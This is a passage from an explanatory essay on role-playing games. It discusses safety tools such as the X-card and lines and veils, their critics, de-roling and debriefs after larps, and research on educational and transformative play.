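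Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different players. Each check-in slightly disrupts players who are already immersed and happy, but it may greatly help those who would otherwise hold back. The best set of signals therefore depends on who is playing. Koljonen saw this at *End of the Line*, a larp about vampires in a nightclub. American players in New Orleans accepted negotiations of half a minute or more before scenes of violence or intimacy. When the larp ran in Berlin in 2017 with both Americans and Europeans, the Europeans found the negotiations clumsy and tended to skip them with people they knew and trusted. Koljonen considers this a failure because it encourages people to play with their friends instead of following the story.

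There is little evidence for either side beyond this sort of experience. Koljonen, Brown and Bowman all helped to design or popularise the signals they recommend. The four runs of New World Magischola had 600 to 700 players, and Brown writes that many felt safer there than in everyday life, but no run went without the signals for comparison. Mochocki studied rules and arguments, not what happened to players. He found the word "safety" 3 times in the Nordic conference's 2010 book and 104 times in the 2018 one. Larpers had begun to write about safety much more, but the count doesn't show whether fewer of them were getting hurt. Bowman and Hugaas reviewed 105 texts to compare philosophies of safety, and warn of survivor bias in what communities believe about their own practices. Players whom the signals failed may never come back, so those who remain will tend to think the signals work.

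If signals do make players braver, they could also lead some into scenes where they freeze and can't use the signals. Asking only whether players felt safe or played more intensely could miss this. To test for it, an organiser with many runs of the same larp could teach the full set of signals at half of them, chosen at random, and only "cut" at the rest. A month later, someone other than the organiser could ask all the players, including those who had left early, whether there was a scene they wished they had stopped.

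## What do tabletop safety tools do, and why are they disputed?

Tabletop players mostly sit and talk, so they can interrupt a game more easily than larpers, who need signals that work while someone is shouting at them or gripping their arm. Tabletop players can also undo events in the story. If the game master says the ship has sunk and a player objects, the game master can decide that it hasn't. Some tabletop safety tools rely on undoing events in this way, and others are agreements that players make before the game starts.

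Debate about player safety is older than most of the tools. White's (2020) *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013* traces the arguments among designers connected with The Forge, the forum where Edwards developed his ideas about stance. By 2019 there were enough tools for Kienna Shaw and Lauren Bryant-Monk to start a toolkit that collects them. The Strong National Museum of Play recommends the toolkit in *Keeping the Adventure Fun for Everyone*.

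To see what the main safety tools do, imagine that Anna and Ben's group is starting a campaign about a merchant ship's crew. Nora, who knows only Ben, has joined. When she was nine, a sailing boat capsized on top of her. She likes pirate films, but some descriptions of drowning still make her panic.

### Agreements before play

A *session zero* is a meeting before the first session. Roll20's *Guest Blog* (2024) describes it as a chance to discuss expectations and choose safety tools. If the game master says she is planning storms and shipwrecks, Nora can ask for changes or decide not to play, which is much easier than leaving in week six. But a session zero helps only with what people bring up. Femia's *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs* quotes a player whose group rolled dice for their characters' abilities, introduced the characters and got "the general gist" of the setting. Nora could sit through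 a meeting like that without anyone mentioning water.

Edwards developed *lines and veils* in the early 2000s (published dates range from 2001 to 2005). A line is a subject the group leaves out completely. A veil covers something that can happen in the story but that nobody describes. For example, the ship starts to sink, and the next scene takes place on a beach. If Nora asks for a line at drowning, she won't have to hear about a drowning sailor. But she has to reveal a fear to people she barely knows, and she may put the line in the wrong place. In week three, a customs officer holds a smuggler's head in a bucket of water to make him talk. The smuggler survives, so nobody has crossed the line, but Nora feels sick.

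In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, Stavropoulos explains why he doesn't use lines. In a comedy game, one player said she didn't want any non-consensual sex, then had her own character attempt a sexual assault. She had meant that she didn't want it to happen to her character. He has also found that people who ask for a line are often the ones who bring the subject into the game, perhaps because talking about it made them think of it.

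A *consent checklist*, such as the one in Sean K. Reynolds and Shanna Germain's *Consent in Gaming* (2019), lets players mark how they feel about particular subjects, so they don't have to raise them themselves. If the game master collects the sheets privately, Nora can mark drowning without telling the other players that the fear is hers.

A checklist can't include everything, though. Stavropoulos names nearly eighty common triggers, meaning things that can set off a traumatic reaction. They include drowning, but also uncertainty and competition, which few games could do without. His own trauma comes from a car accident, but certain snowstorms trigger it rather than cars. Nora might cope with a shipwreck but panic at the sound of knocking on wood, and she may not know this until it happens. In *Beyond Consent*, Spencer calls such fears "unknown unknowns" and treats them as a problem for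 any consent players give in advance.

### Changing a scene during play

Stavropoulos created the *X-card* in 2013, originally for games between strangers. It is an index card with an X on it, placed in the middle of the table. Anyone, including the game master, can tap the card or hold it up when something makes them uncomfortable, and the group edits that thing out of the story without requiring an explanation.

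In week five, the game master says the hatch has jammed, the hold is filling with water, and someone is knocking on the hull. Nora taps the card. The game master says the hatch opens after all, and the crew climbs out on deck. Ben can't keep the scene by arguing that his character would have locked the hatch.

The X-card works for things that nobody predicted, but by the time Nora taps it, she has already heard the knocking. The game master may also have removed the wrong thing, because a tap doesn't show whether the water, the hatch or the noise bothered her. Stavropoulos recommends taking a break and asking the player in private if the problem isn't clear.

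Stavropoulos has seen people use the card hundreds of times, often for minor things. A player who was trying to give up smoking tapped it when a character lit a cigarette, and someone else used it to remove funny elves from a realistic horror game. He encourages these minor uses because they get people used to the card and, as with the tap-out in larps, keep the serious reasons private. He often taps it himself early in a game and moves it closer to players who seem less confident.

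Beau Jágr Sheldon's *Script Change RPG Toolbox* gives players more choices, named after video controls. "Rewind" takes the story back so the group can replay it differently, "fast forward" skips ahead, and "pause" briefly stops play. Players can also go through a scene slowly, "frame by frame", and talk about the game afterwards in a "wrap meeting". Sheldon published the final version in July 2023, after ten years of research and testing. If Nora is happy for the crew to be trapped but doesn't want to sit through it, she can ask to fast-forward to the rescue. The others learn much more from this than from a tap on a card, but she has to work out what she wants while she is frightened.

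The larp designer Eirik Fatland devised the *open door* policy, which lets anyone leave the game at any time. *Playing With Care* lists reasons from needing the toilet to needing an emotional break. The X-card, by contrast, lets a player get past one problem and keep playing, as a commenter notes in the forum thread *Have You Used The X Card Or Seen It Used In Person?* If Nora is shaking, changing the story may not help, and ten minutes in the kitchen might. But the others may think she has gone to make tea, and the scene in the hold could still be going on when she comes back.

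### The case for a cheap refusal

Nora could have said "please stop" without any tool, but supporters of the tools think that this is harder than it sounds, particularly for a newcomer, because she would be interrupting people who are enjoying themselves and might have to justify it. Refusing is easier if everyone has agreed in advance that a tap is enough. Gnome Stew's *Safety as Risk Management* answers readers who feared that the tools would water games down by saying that the goal is to play "harder AND safer".

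Critics correctly object that the X-card gives one player a veto, and the example of the funny elves shows that the veto covers taste as well as trauma. A player could tap the card whenever her ship was about to lose a battle, and the others would find it awkward to object because they aren't supposed to ask why. But a game master already decides most of what happens in a scene, often without consulting anyone, so the card mainly gives players a small share of that power. If the group suspects Nora of using the card to avoid losing, they can talk to her between sessions. It is harder to know what to do if she sincerely needs to tap it at every mention of deep water. In that case she probably needs a different game, since the others signed up for one about a ship.

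Other critics worry that tools replace conversation. In the comments below EN World's *RPG Evolution*, an article about bleed and *Consent in Gaming*, one person argues that X-cards are clutter and "discourage verbal communication". When the discussion turned to a player whose father had recently died, a supporter said that an X-card would have had the same result as talking. The critic asked why, in that case, anyone needed the card. The case for the card depends on players who would use it but wouldn't speak up, such as those who can't easily talk when they are upset. For a group of old friends who interrupt each other freely, the critic may well be right. Stavropoulos doesn't always use the card. He introduces it with a short speech saying that the players matter more than the game, and he considers the speech more important than the card.

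The blogger Idiomdrottning wants people to care about safety but objects to convention games that start with a long list of gestures and cards. Idiomdrottning's home group rules out a few topics, uses one gesture for speaking out of character, and lets players leave. This seems sensible, since a frightened player is more likely to remember one signal than many.

The most damaging criticism, which also applies to larp signals, is that the tools depend on the person least able to use them. *We Are Not Therapists* (2018) describes games in which the organiser had explained the X-card, taken breaks and asked everyone how they were. Play still kept getting rougher, and nobody tapped the card because each player was waiting to see how much they could stand. A group that has an X-card might take silence as a sign that everyone is fine. Stavropoulos warns against this, and says "but you didn't use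 the X-Card" is no defence if a player complains afterwards.

### P. H. Lee's criticism of the X-card

P. H. Lee, a role-player with post-traumatic stress disorder, made a different objection in a 2017 post, which *Holding Space for Trauma at the Table* quotes at length. Lee argues that tools like the X-card are meant to deal with an interruption and get everyone back to normal play. But once something has triggered Lee, the traumatic experience has begun and changing the story can't stop it. The group can only influence whether the experience does more damage or helps Lee recover. In Lee's view, denial and pressure to return to normal do damage, and the card involves both, because the group agrees that the event never happened and nobody asks about it, which is similar to how abusers often silence people.

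Lee proposed the Luxton technique instead. Players discuss traumatic material openly, and someone who has been triggered can talk about it if they want to and then take control of that part of the story. Nora might tell the others about the boat, keep the hold and the water in the story, and decide that her character breaks the hatch open and pulls the cabin boy out with her.

Several people who replied to the quotation agreed that players should be kind to someone in this state but doubted that players could provide a healing experience. One, a therapist who works with trauma survivors and runs general therapy groups, had seen whole groups of six to eight people become distressed when one member described a trauma. The therapist now asks members to talk about how their trauma affects them without describing it in detail. Players might become a captive audience for a story that triggers some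 of them too.

Both sides have a point because players have conflicting needs. If Ben's cousin drowned last year, Nora may need to talk about the boat while Ben may need not to hear about it. The X-card suits Ben and the Luxton technique suits Nora. A group can find out what its players need only by asking, and should probably ask before anyone is in distress. Lee's claim about recovery is a psychological one that nobody has tested at a gaming table, but the criticism of the card doesn't depend on it, because a group can listen to Nora for two minutes without trying to cure her. Stavropoulos has since added a warning that the card may remind some people of being told that something real never happened, and he now tells groups to ask whether everyone wants to use it.

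### Research on safety and consent

Bowman and Hugaas reviewed 105 texts, 79 popular and 26 scholarly, mostly from Nordic larp and communities close to it. They conclude that psychological safety is a perception, not a fact. Explicit rules make some players feel safer and others less safe, for instance because they become afraid of hurting someone. Bowman and Hugaas also think the dispute gets heated because each side is defending something it needs. A player who asks for a line, meaning a topic to keep out of the game, wants safety, and a game master who resents the request may feel she is losing creative freedom.

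This explains why no set of tools will reassure everybody, but reassurance isn't the only aim, since Nora could feel perfectly safe until the knocking starts. Bowman and Hugaas warn that some groups stop worrying about safety once they have adopted a few tools. Both acknowledge that they have worked on safety at larps, and they chose to concentrate on writers who put players' safety ahead of the rules and individual enjoyment. Their analysis therefore covers disagreements among people who broadly favour such practices more fully than the views of those who reject them.

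Femia collected 303 stories from Reddit about "nightmare" game masters. In 76 of them, the game master and players had clearly failed to tell each other what they expected. In 24, players worried that raising a problem would ruin the game. One player kept quiet because "I didn't want to be the one ruining other people's fun". Femia argues that players can't give informed consent to a game until they and the game master understand each other's expectations.

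Better conversations beforehand might have prevented some of these disasters. In 132 stories the game master was controlling, for example by forcing the players to follow a planned plot, and Femia judged that 58 of these game masters hadn't meant to upset anyone. But the other 74 stories showed signs of malicious or otherwise problematic intent. Discussing expectations may not stop a game master who wants to humiliate a player, since he may already understand hers very well. These numbers don't show how common such behavior is in ordinary games, because people post on such forums to complain, and Femia heard only one side.

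Few of the stories mention whether the group used safety tools, so readers can't tell from them whether tools would have helped. No study appears to have compared groups that use the tools with groups that don't. A simple comparison could mislead, because considerate groups may adopt tools sooner, and other groups may adopt them only after something has gone badly wrong.

### Saying no in front of an audience

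Some groups broadcast their games, which makes play harder to interrupt. In *It's All Fun and Games 'Til Somebody Loses an I*, Klein and Voorhees (2024) analysed a scene from *Far Verona*, a science-fiction campaign on YouTube. In March 2020, a player they call EE was playing Johnny, a robot who needed repairs. The game master, Adam Koebel, played a mechanic called Rocket, who took Johnny into a back room, made advances to him and used a device to give him a "robot orgasm". Klein and Voorhees describe this as a sexual assault on the character that EE experienced too. The session stopped there, the series never resumed, and EE and Koebel's friendship ended.

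EE had refused several times without saying no. When Rocket called Johnny beautiful, she answered "Thanks, buddy!" and went back to discussing repairs. She pushed her own chair away from the computer as she described Johnny stepping back. Then, speaking as herself, she said she didn't think anyone had programmed Johnny to recognise attraction. Koebel evidently noticed some of this, because he had Rocket tremble and scold himself like someone who has just been turned down, but he continued the scene.

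Klein and Voorhees object to treating what followed as bleed that simply happened to EE. The word suggests that feelings leak through a boundary by themselves, which makes it easy to forget that people's actions caused them. When another character offered to go with Johnny, Koebel started to describe Rocket's reaction, then made EE roll dice to see whether Johnny noticed it. Johnny didn't, and went alone. During the assault, Koebel described what was happening to "you", although EE kept referring to Johnny as "he". Klein and Voorhees think this made her more likely to carry the experience out of the game. That is plausible, but game masters routinely say "you", and we can't tell from a recording how much difference it made here.

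Koebel apologised and said that the group should have discussed lines and veils, as he usually did. Klein and Voorhees doubt that the usual tools would have been enough. People seldom refuse outright in ordinary conversation, and players with an audience are under extra pressure to stay in character and finish the story. The players had agreed that Johnny would call "help" if he was in danger, but this was a signal between characters, and EE had no signal to use as a player.

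They are probably right that EE would have found it hard to use an X-card with thousands of people watching. A line against sexual scenes would have required less of her, because she could have asked for it before the broadcast. Another player, Vana, could also have used an X-card. She was visibly worried and at one point rolled her eyes at Rocket's behaviour. Her character was in another room and couldn't intervene, but players can use an X-card wherever their characters are.

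## How do players leave a character behind after play?

Some players feel low for days after a weekend larp. Larpers call this the post-larp blues or "post-larp depression", which is also the title of a 2014 article by Bowman and Evan Torner. It isn't a medical diagnosis. Many groups try to ease the return to everyday life with *de-roling*, a set of deliberate steps for leaving a character, and a *debrief*, a structured conversation about what happened and how players feel.

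### The post-larp blues

In *There and Back Again* (Journal of Consumer Research, 2023), Davide Orazi and Tom van Laer studied what happens to players after they go home. Orazi took part in four larps, and the study draws on 29 interviews. Seven people who had played *Conscience*, the larp inspired by *Westworld*, also kept diaries for the following week.

One diarist, called Ashley in the study, craved company and wanted to tell his stories. On the second day he warned his boss that he wouldn't get much done. On the third he felt no better and struggled not to lose his temper with his daughter. Over the next two days he was torn between wanting contact and wanting to hide, but he began to make sense of what had happened. Other players had no such trouble. A woman who had disliked the world of another larp said she would miss nothing in it. Nobody seems to have measured how long the blues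 usually last, and seven volunteers' diaries aren't enough to establish it.

The interviews and diaries contain examples of several likely causes. Players lose a group they have lived with for days, and Ashley found no such closeness at home. They also go back to their routines. A woman who had played a writer at *Conscience*'s theme park said her stories mattered there but not in her real writing jobs, and she still missed that feeling two years later. Players are often exhausted too. *Conscience* lasted sixty hours, and the desert nights were cold. Some players also have unresolved feelings. Ashley's character had watched his sister being raped, which brought back what had happened to a friend of Ashley's at university.

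Tampere University's *Post-Play Activities as Part of Larp Design*, a summary of an article by Maury Brown, adds the "moral hangover" of having played a villain and the regret of hearing about good scenes one wasn't in. These causes need different remedies, since a few nights' sleep will help with exhaustion but not with returning to a dull job.

Orazi and van Laer use "bleed" for any trace that the experience leaves in ordinary life, including the blues. But the blues differ from bleed-out in the usual sense, where something of the character's stays with the player. The woman on the bus has bleed-out if she is sad about the innkeeper's son, and the blues if she is sad because there will be no inn to wake up in tomorrow. The second sadness is only the player's, because the innkeeper doesn't know that her inn was a rented scout hut.

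People also get the blues without having played a character. Orazi and van Laer cite research on pilgrims who came home from the Camino de Santiago feeling empty and disoriented, and on weekend skydivers who had cravings on Monday. In *Safety and Community Container Setting*, Bowman, Diakolambrianou and colleagues mention players who feel low after conventions and conferences, some of which involve no role-playing.

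De-roling is meant to separate a player from her character, so it might reduce bleed-out. But it may not help a player who is sad that the game is over, because the ceremony makes the ending more definite. A phone call from another player would probably help her more. Some players go back to the fiction instead. After *Conscience*, one man rushed to watch the new episodes of *Westworld*, while several others were afraid that science fiction on television would make their bleed worse.

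### De-roling step by step

Suppose the accountant who played the inquisitor, Brother Anselm, is called Martin, and Julia played the prisoner, Agnes. When the organisers end the game, they ask everyone to stand in a circle.

First, each player takes off something that belongs to the character, such as a name badge or a piece of costume, and puts it in the middle. Martin puts down Anselm's iron cross. This may not break a habit at once. One player whom Orazi and van Laer quote kept reaching for his character's rings after the larp and jokingly asked about rehab for ring addiction. He was weaning himself off them and had gone from three to two. The day after *Conscience*, Orazi and another player were sitting outside a bar in Malaga when the wind knocked over a sign, and both grabbed for guns they were no longer wearing.

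Next, Martin says, "I was Brother Anselm. I am Martin." From now on he talks about Anselm in the third person, saying "Anselm threatened her" instead of "I threatened her".

Then each player names one quality of the character to keep and one to leave behind. Martin would like to keep Anselm's patience and leave behind his certainty. Players can also write a letter to their character.

Finally, the players greet each other by their own names. Julia has spent two days being afraid of a man called Anselm. When she shakes his hand and says "Hello, Martin", she gets some practice at seeing him as somebody else.

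Bowman's *Returning to the Real World* (2014) recommends using the third person in the debrief as well, so that a player says "My character felt scared when your character screamed at her" instead of "you yelled at me, which made me feel scared". This avoids blaming Martin for what Anselm did. But if Julia herself was scared, the recommended sentence leaves out the feeling the debrief is supposed to bring up. "I was scared when Anselm screamed at Agnes" would be more accurate and still wouldn't blame Martin.

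The third person is also wrong for things that players did as players. If the guard's player had ignored Julia's tap-out, saying that one character had held another's arm would be misleading, because Julia tapped as a player. She should take that complaint to the organisers.

### A structured debrief

Role-players borrowed the debrief from theatre, educational games and military exercises. In a nursing simulation, a teacher may begin by asking students how they felt, then discuss what they did well or badly, and end with a new case to test what they have learned. Brodie Atwater describes this model in *We Need to Talk* (2016), a literature review in the International Journal of Role-Playing. Larp debriefs mostly deal with feelings, though educational larps can use them for both feelings and learning. AnyWear Academy's *Debrief Template*, written for a larp-based camp, has participants talk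 out of character at the end of every day, partly so that staff can adjust the remaining schedule.

Debriefs have no standard length. After three-day games in her campaign, Bowman held an optional two-hour debrief over dinner, in groups of three to six. Players spent one or two rounds describing their most profound emotional experiences, then a last round on their happiest moment. She also mentions a much shorter version, in which players talk in pairs for two or three minutes and then each speak to the whole group for thirty seconds.

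A moderator keeps time so that everyone gets an equal turn, and anyone may pass. Someone other than an organiser can moderate, since organisers are usually busy. Players don't comment on what others say. Bowman and colleagues compare this rule with the sharing phase of psychodrama, a therapy in which people act out situations.

Martin says he enjoyed shouting at Agnes and was ashamed of enjoying it. Nobody tells him he was brilliant, or that he shouldn't worry. Julia passes in the first round. In the second, she talks about the guard who secretly brought Agnes bread. She doesn't mention Anselm's threat to burn the sister, which made Julia leave the scene, and nobody asks her about it.

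Some feelings take longer to come out. At the American run of *Mad About the Boy*, a Norwegian larp, players talked in pairs, then in small and larger groups, then all together. The organisers also put them in groups of three "de-roling buddies", who exchanged email addresses and agreed to be available for serious conversations later. Players kept writing to the group's mailing list for at least a week. If Martin and Julia's larp had buddies too, Julia could write to one of hers on Wednesday about the threat.

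Organisers disagree about whether Martin and Julia should debrief in the same group. Martin might not admit in front of Julia that he enjoyed the shouting, but she might be relieved to hear that he was ashamed. Bowman suggests that a debrief in several stages may satisfy both sides, because players can choose what to say in a small group and what to say to everyone.

Critics complain that debriefs take too long, pressure people to speak, and give too much attention to whoever had a bad time. Some players don't want other people's feelings to change how they see their own weekend. Bowman thinks good moderation can solve much of this. She wants players to be free to opt out but "highly encouraged" to take part. That combination is awkward because a tired player who has already declined may give in to repeated encouragement. Brown's list of post-play activities includes "Leave Me Alone", for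 people who prefer to deal with the experience alone. That seems better because it makes going home early an ordinary choice.

### War stories

Without a debrief, players will still talk about the game. They tell war stories, such as the one about the night Brother Anselm set fire to his own sleeve. Bowman describes the tone as funny or excited whatever the subject. She thinks these stories are healthy because they turn a confusing experience into an orderly one and give the player some distance from it. They also strengthen friendships. (Bowman and colleagues prefer the word "narrativizing", since "war story" can be hurtful to people who have lived through a war.)

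But players find it hard to tell a table of laughing people that they are still upset. Julia could get a laugh by describing Agnes's terrible lies under questioning, and everyone would assume that she had loved the scene. In a debrief, she gets a turn without having to be entertaining, and the moderator asks what she felt rather than what happened next. Moderators cut long war stories short for this reason. A group can easily hold the debrief first and go to the pub afterwards.

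### Separation, threshold and return

Larp writers often explain these practices with a theory of ritual. The ethnographer Arnold van Gennep divided rites of passage into three phases, in which people separate from their ordinary lives, spend time outside their usual roles, and then return. The anthropologist Victor Turner developed the idea of the middle phase, called *liminal* from the Latin word for threshold. In a larp, players separate through workshops and costumes, are in the liminal phase during play, and return through de-roling and the debrief.

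In *Ritualizing the LARP Experience*, an essay published by By Night Studios, Bowman argues that rituals work best when all three phases are distinct. Long campaigns blur the phases. Someone who plays a vampire once a month may spend the weeks between sessions planning the character's next move and exchanging messages in character, so she never fully returns to ordinary life. Bowman thinks this can make the unpleasant effects of bleed more likely.

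This is a reasonable way to organise an evening, but the comparison doesn't show that players need a ceremony to get back to normal, since people manage without one after a sad film. De-roling also has a different aim from van Gennep's rites, which usually change a person's standing, so that a boy returns as a man or a couple returns married. De-roling is supposed to return Martin to how he was when he arrived on Friday.

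Many players would like to come back a little different. One woman told Orazi and van Laer that after playing a stubborn, impulsive character, quite unlike herself, she started to behave that way in real life, which helped her. The shy woman who commanded an army would lose something valuable if she left behind the commander's loud voice as well as the commander's temper.

Asking players what they want to keep and what they want to leave is meant to solve this problem, but it assumes that they can choose. The shy woman won't necessarily stop snapping at people just because she told the circle she would. Some qualities may also be hard to separate. If the commander was decisive partly because she never listened, saying so won't be enough to keep one quality and leave the other. The exercise may still help as a reminder, because when the woman interrupts a colleague on Thursday, she may recognise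 the commander's habit and apologise.

### Does debriefing help?

No study appears to have compared larp players who had a debrief with players who didn't. In 2016 Atwater found no evidence that debriefing makes larp safer. According to Monash Lens' *‘Reality bleed’, and the blurred lines of live-action role-playing* (2022), the organisers of *Conscience* offered several debrief exercises to reduce bleed in the following days. Ashley still had a bad week, but his diary can't show whether a debrief would have made it better or worse.

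Researchers have tested something similar, called psychological debriefing, on people who had been through real traumas. Someone talks the person through the event soon after it happens, in the hope of preventing lasting harm. Atwater reports that the results are mostly discouraging. In a 1997 trial, burn patients who had individual debriefing did worse than those who didn't. A 2002 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, also found worse outcomes for post-traumatic stress disorder among trauma victims who had individual debriefing within a month. A 2015 review of debriefing after childbirth found no evidence for or against it. Defenders reply that the burn patients were debriefed later than usual, and individually rather than in a group.

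Atwater argues that the harmful results shouldn't be generalised to larp. Larp debriefs happen in groups, immediately after play, and the players have been through a fictional event. Their main purpose is to help players return to ordinary life, not to treat them. These differences are real, but they show only that larp debriefs might be harmless. Atwater also cites Bowman and Torner's view that role-playing is more likely to stir up an old trauma than to cause a new one. That makes the trauma studies more relevant to someone like Julia. If Anselm's threat reminded her of something that really happened, a debrief could lead her to relive it in front of near-strangers at the end of an exhausting weekend.

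The trauma studies are therefore a good reason to let players pass and not press them for details, but not a reason to abandon debriefs. A debrief may also reveal that someone needs more help than the other players can give in one evening.

Organisers could test whether debriefs work by randomly assigning half the players to a debrief and the other half to an equally long dinner, then asking everyone about their mood each day for two weeks. If both groups recovered equally well, the debrief's turns and questions would probably matter less than having company.

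## Can bleed-out be used to teach or to change people?

The shy woman who commanded an army in a larp went for fun, and nobody planned for her to become more decisive. Some designers do plan such changes. They write games for naval cadets, managers, schoolchildren and people still working out who they are, hoping that something of the character will stay with the player.

### The theory of transformative play

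Bowman and Hugaas have developed a theory of how such *transformative play* could work. The alibi lowers a player's unconscious identity defence, so she dares to act in ways she normally wouldn't and experiences what that is like. After the game she processes the experience, for instance by calming down and putting it into words, and reflects on how it relates to her own life. Finally she integrates it by doing something differently at home or at work.

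In *The Epiphany Experiment*, Bowman says she has often played healers with an unshakable faith in the power of love, although she herself struggles with anxiety, low self-esteem and a loss of faith in humanity. She doubts she would have known that such a state of mind was possible without these characters. She concluded that she could be that person "if I practice", though she had to do the practising in her own life.

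She and two colleagues designed *Epiphany* (2017) for this purpose. The larp ran for a weekend near Austin, Texas, and was about a spiritual retreat. Players first filled in a long questionnaire about their own memories, beliefs and rituals, and used the answers in their characters. During play, mentors led the other characters through activities such as tarot readings and ecstatic dance. Bowman writes that testimonials suggest the larp achieved its goals for some players.

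In this theory, a player needs the alibi during the game but has to give some of it up afterwards, because she has nothing to reflect on if everything she did was "just the character". Bowman acknowledges that an alibi can make a game harder to process. Bowman and colleagues also distinguish a player's "growth edge", where discomfort is still constructive, from emotional flooding, which can stop her from reflecting at all. If they are right, the game designs that produce the most bleed may not teach the most.

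The best-supported claim is that play gives people strong experiences, as Montola's interviews showed. Players also say that characters free them to act differently, but there seems to be no measure of identity defence that could show whether an alibi lowers it. The value of reflection is mostly assumed, because larp debriefs remain untested. In *Dungeons & Dragons in Schools*, an opinion paper about anxious pupils, Hatton and House (2026) expect confidence to carry over only if pupils can connect the game with situations outside it. They call their proposed mechanisms plausible but not established.

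Many players are sure that role-playing changes them in lasting ways. Heather Shay found that tabletop players often feel the hobby makes them better people, according to New Books Network's *Heather Shay, "Identity Building Among Role-Playing Gamers"*, a summary of her 2025 book. Snodgrass and colleagues' survey linked players' bonds with their characters to a better view of themselves, but couldn't show which came first. Asking people other than the player would help, as one course did.

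### Five larps on a tall ship

Sixty-four first-year cadets from the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy were crossing the Atlantic on the *Statsraad Lehmkuhl* in February 2020. Between Tenerife and Bermuda, Maria Kolseth Jensen, a third-year cadet, ran five larp sessions with each team. The sessions were *educational larp*, or edu-larp, which is larp used for teaching.

In her bachelor's thesis, *Larp in leadership development*, Jensen (2020) explains that she wanted to teach *role flexibility*, which means being able to tell what a team needs and having a wide range of behaviours to choose from. People in a new team tend to settle into whatever they already do well. Jensen thought that cadets kept to those roles because they were afraid of failing in front of each other, and that playing a character could let them blame a failure on the character.

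Each session lasted 70 minutes. In a 20-minute workshop, the cadets warmed up and chose characters, and Jensen encouraged them to pick ones they would find difficult. Each character emphasised one function that a group needs: looking after people, controlling the work, opposing the others or following them. In one scenario, the characters ran a nearly bankrupt apple pie factory. Jensen came in as a supervisor, gave them a problem, left, and returned near the end of the half-hour scene to demand their plan.

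In four of the five sessions, half the team played while the other half watched and filled in forms about particular characters. In the 20-minute debrief, the players said how they felt as themselves and what they had learned. The observers then described moments when a player had portrayed the character well, and how this had affected the group.

Jensen assessed the course with a questionnaire and with a test that the academy already used. In the test, team members rated how often they had seen each other show 24 kinds of behaviour in recent weeks. The cadets took it shortly before the larps and again about two weeks afterwards. Jensen compared their results with those of the previous year's class, which had taken the same tests on the same voyage without any larps. The two classes had 116 cadets in total.

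The cadets who had larped improved, but not significantly more than the previous class. Their questionnaire answers alone would have made the course look like a success, since about 66% said that the sessions had made them better at observing other cadets, and 41% that their range of behaviour had become broader.

The larps may still have had an effect. Most cadets spent only about an hour and a half in character, during a ten-week voyage already meant to teach them teamwork. The classes also differed in other ways; for example, six of the cadets who larped had war experience from Afghanistan, and nobody in the earlier class did. The score Jensen used mainly measures a person's influence in the team, so a cadet who learned when to keep quiet might not have scored any higher.

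Jensen concludes that larp can be beneficial, partly because the cadets who liked the sessions and played challenging characters reported the most development. But her measure of liking included whether cadets thought what they had learned would help them as leaders, and people who think so will also tend to say they have developed. She wrote, ran and evaluated the sessions herself, and admits that her hopes for the project probably influenced her observations.

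### Larps for managers

In *Playing with Leadership*, Hartyándi and van Bilsen (2024) looked for larps designed from the start to develop leadership and found four, including Jensen's larps. They had each designed one of the four, and each analysed the other's.

Van Bilsen's *MoveOn* deliberately uses bleed. Eight to twelve real managers play the managers of a failing travel company on a two-day retreat. The organisers ask each participant what she wants to learn, such as how to set boundaries, then write her a character who will have to do it. Actors play some of the other characters, coaches talk to the participants during and after the larp, and players can ask to replay a scene. The designers had collected data after the larp but were still waiting for an ethical review, so the larp that follows the theory most closely had no published results.

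The other two larps had mostly anecdotal results. *Groundhog*, for example, got high ratings in a university course, but from only four students.

Hartyándi and van Bilsen also describe a 2016 study by Bowman and Standiford of edu-larps for middle-school science pupils. Thirteen pupils believed larp had increased their leadership skills and six thought it had helped somewhat, but the pupils' ratings of their own leadership and teamwork didn't change significantly. Hartyándi and van Bilsen reply that, according to other research, everyone who larps becomes more practised and confident as a leader, whether or not they notice. Like the bleed perception threshold, the idea that people can improve without noticing makes the claim hard to refute. If the gains affect how people behave, other people should be able to see them, but the cadets' team-mates saw no more improvement than the previous class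 had.

As with the shy commander, some of what managers learn in a larp may come from practice rather than bleed. The difference hardly matters for teaching, except that a designer who thinks bleed causes the learning may add emotional strain that the lesson doesn't need.

### Emancipatory bleed

Jonaya Kemper developed the idea of emancipatory bleed while writing about *Fortune & Felicity*, a larp set in the early nineteenth century. Her 2017 essay *The Battle of Primrose Park*, reposted by RPG Research, opens with a character who regards courtship as a war. Kemper is interested in what marginalized players can do for themselves in such a setting. A player chooses a constraint she knows from her own life, plays someone who can resist it, and tries to keep some of that freedom after the game.

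Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair is tired of strangers talking to whoever is pushing it instead of to her. Before a larp, she decides she wants to be free of this and asks to play a duchess whom nobody may address without permission. During the larp, she steers towards crowded receptions where people have to wait for her to speak, and away from a plot where the duchess falls ill and needs nursing. Kemper calls this *navigational play*.

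Afterwards, the player evaluates what happened. Kemper does this through autoethnography, a method in which researchers study their own experience, and she uses images as well as writing. The duchess's player could compare photographs and notes from the weekend with what happens in the following month. For example, a waiter might ask a friend what the player would like to eat, and the player might answer for herself before the friend can.

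Steering can't guarantee this result, because other players may talk over a duchess too, and then the larp repeats what she wanted to escape. Steering doesn't change the waiter either. Kemper presents larp as a tool of self-liberation, which seems a fair description of what a player might achieve alone. Readers can learn from an autoethnography in detail how this felt to one person, but not how often steering works.

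### Trying out a gender

Josephine Baird, who works with Bowman at Uppsala University, has written about trans players who use characters to express, explore and embody gender. One player may already know she is a woman and want somewhere to live as one for a weekend. Another may be unsure and want to find out how it feels. In a larp, either can do this with her own voice, clothes and walk, while other people call her "my lady".

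In *The Transformative Potential of Immersive Experiences Within Role-playing Communities*, Bowman and Baird (2022) argue that society's shared idea of reality can suppress identities that people find authentic. Their larp *Euphoria* takes place in a setting modelled on queer performance spaces, where participants can express a gender or sexuality that feels more like their own.

Suppose a player who has always lived as a man plays a countess and feels enormous relief. She may have recognized something about herself that was true before the larp, since playing the countess didn't give her a gender. Many people play characters of another gender without drawing such a conclusion, so playing one isn't enough to show what a player's gender is. The alibi lets her try this without announcing anything. She can say it was only a part if it feels wrong, or if it feels right and she is frightened.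 Going home may be harder for her than for other players if her family uses a name that nobody has called her all weekend.

Some therapists use tabletop games with clients, including groups of LGBTQ adolescents exploring their identity. *Mastering Your Dragons* (Rosenblad, Wolford and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-year-old who lost her fear of ghosts after a game in which she defeated a villain who was faking them. The paper gives case examples without comparison groups and calls for more research.

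### Choosing the lesson for someone else

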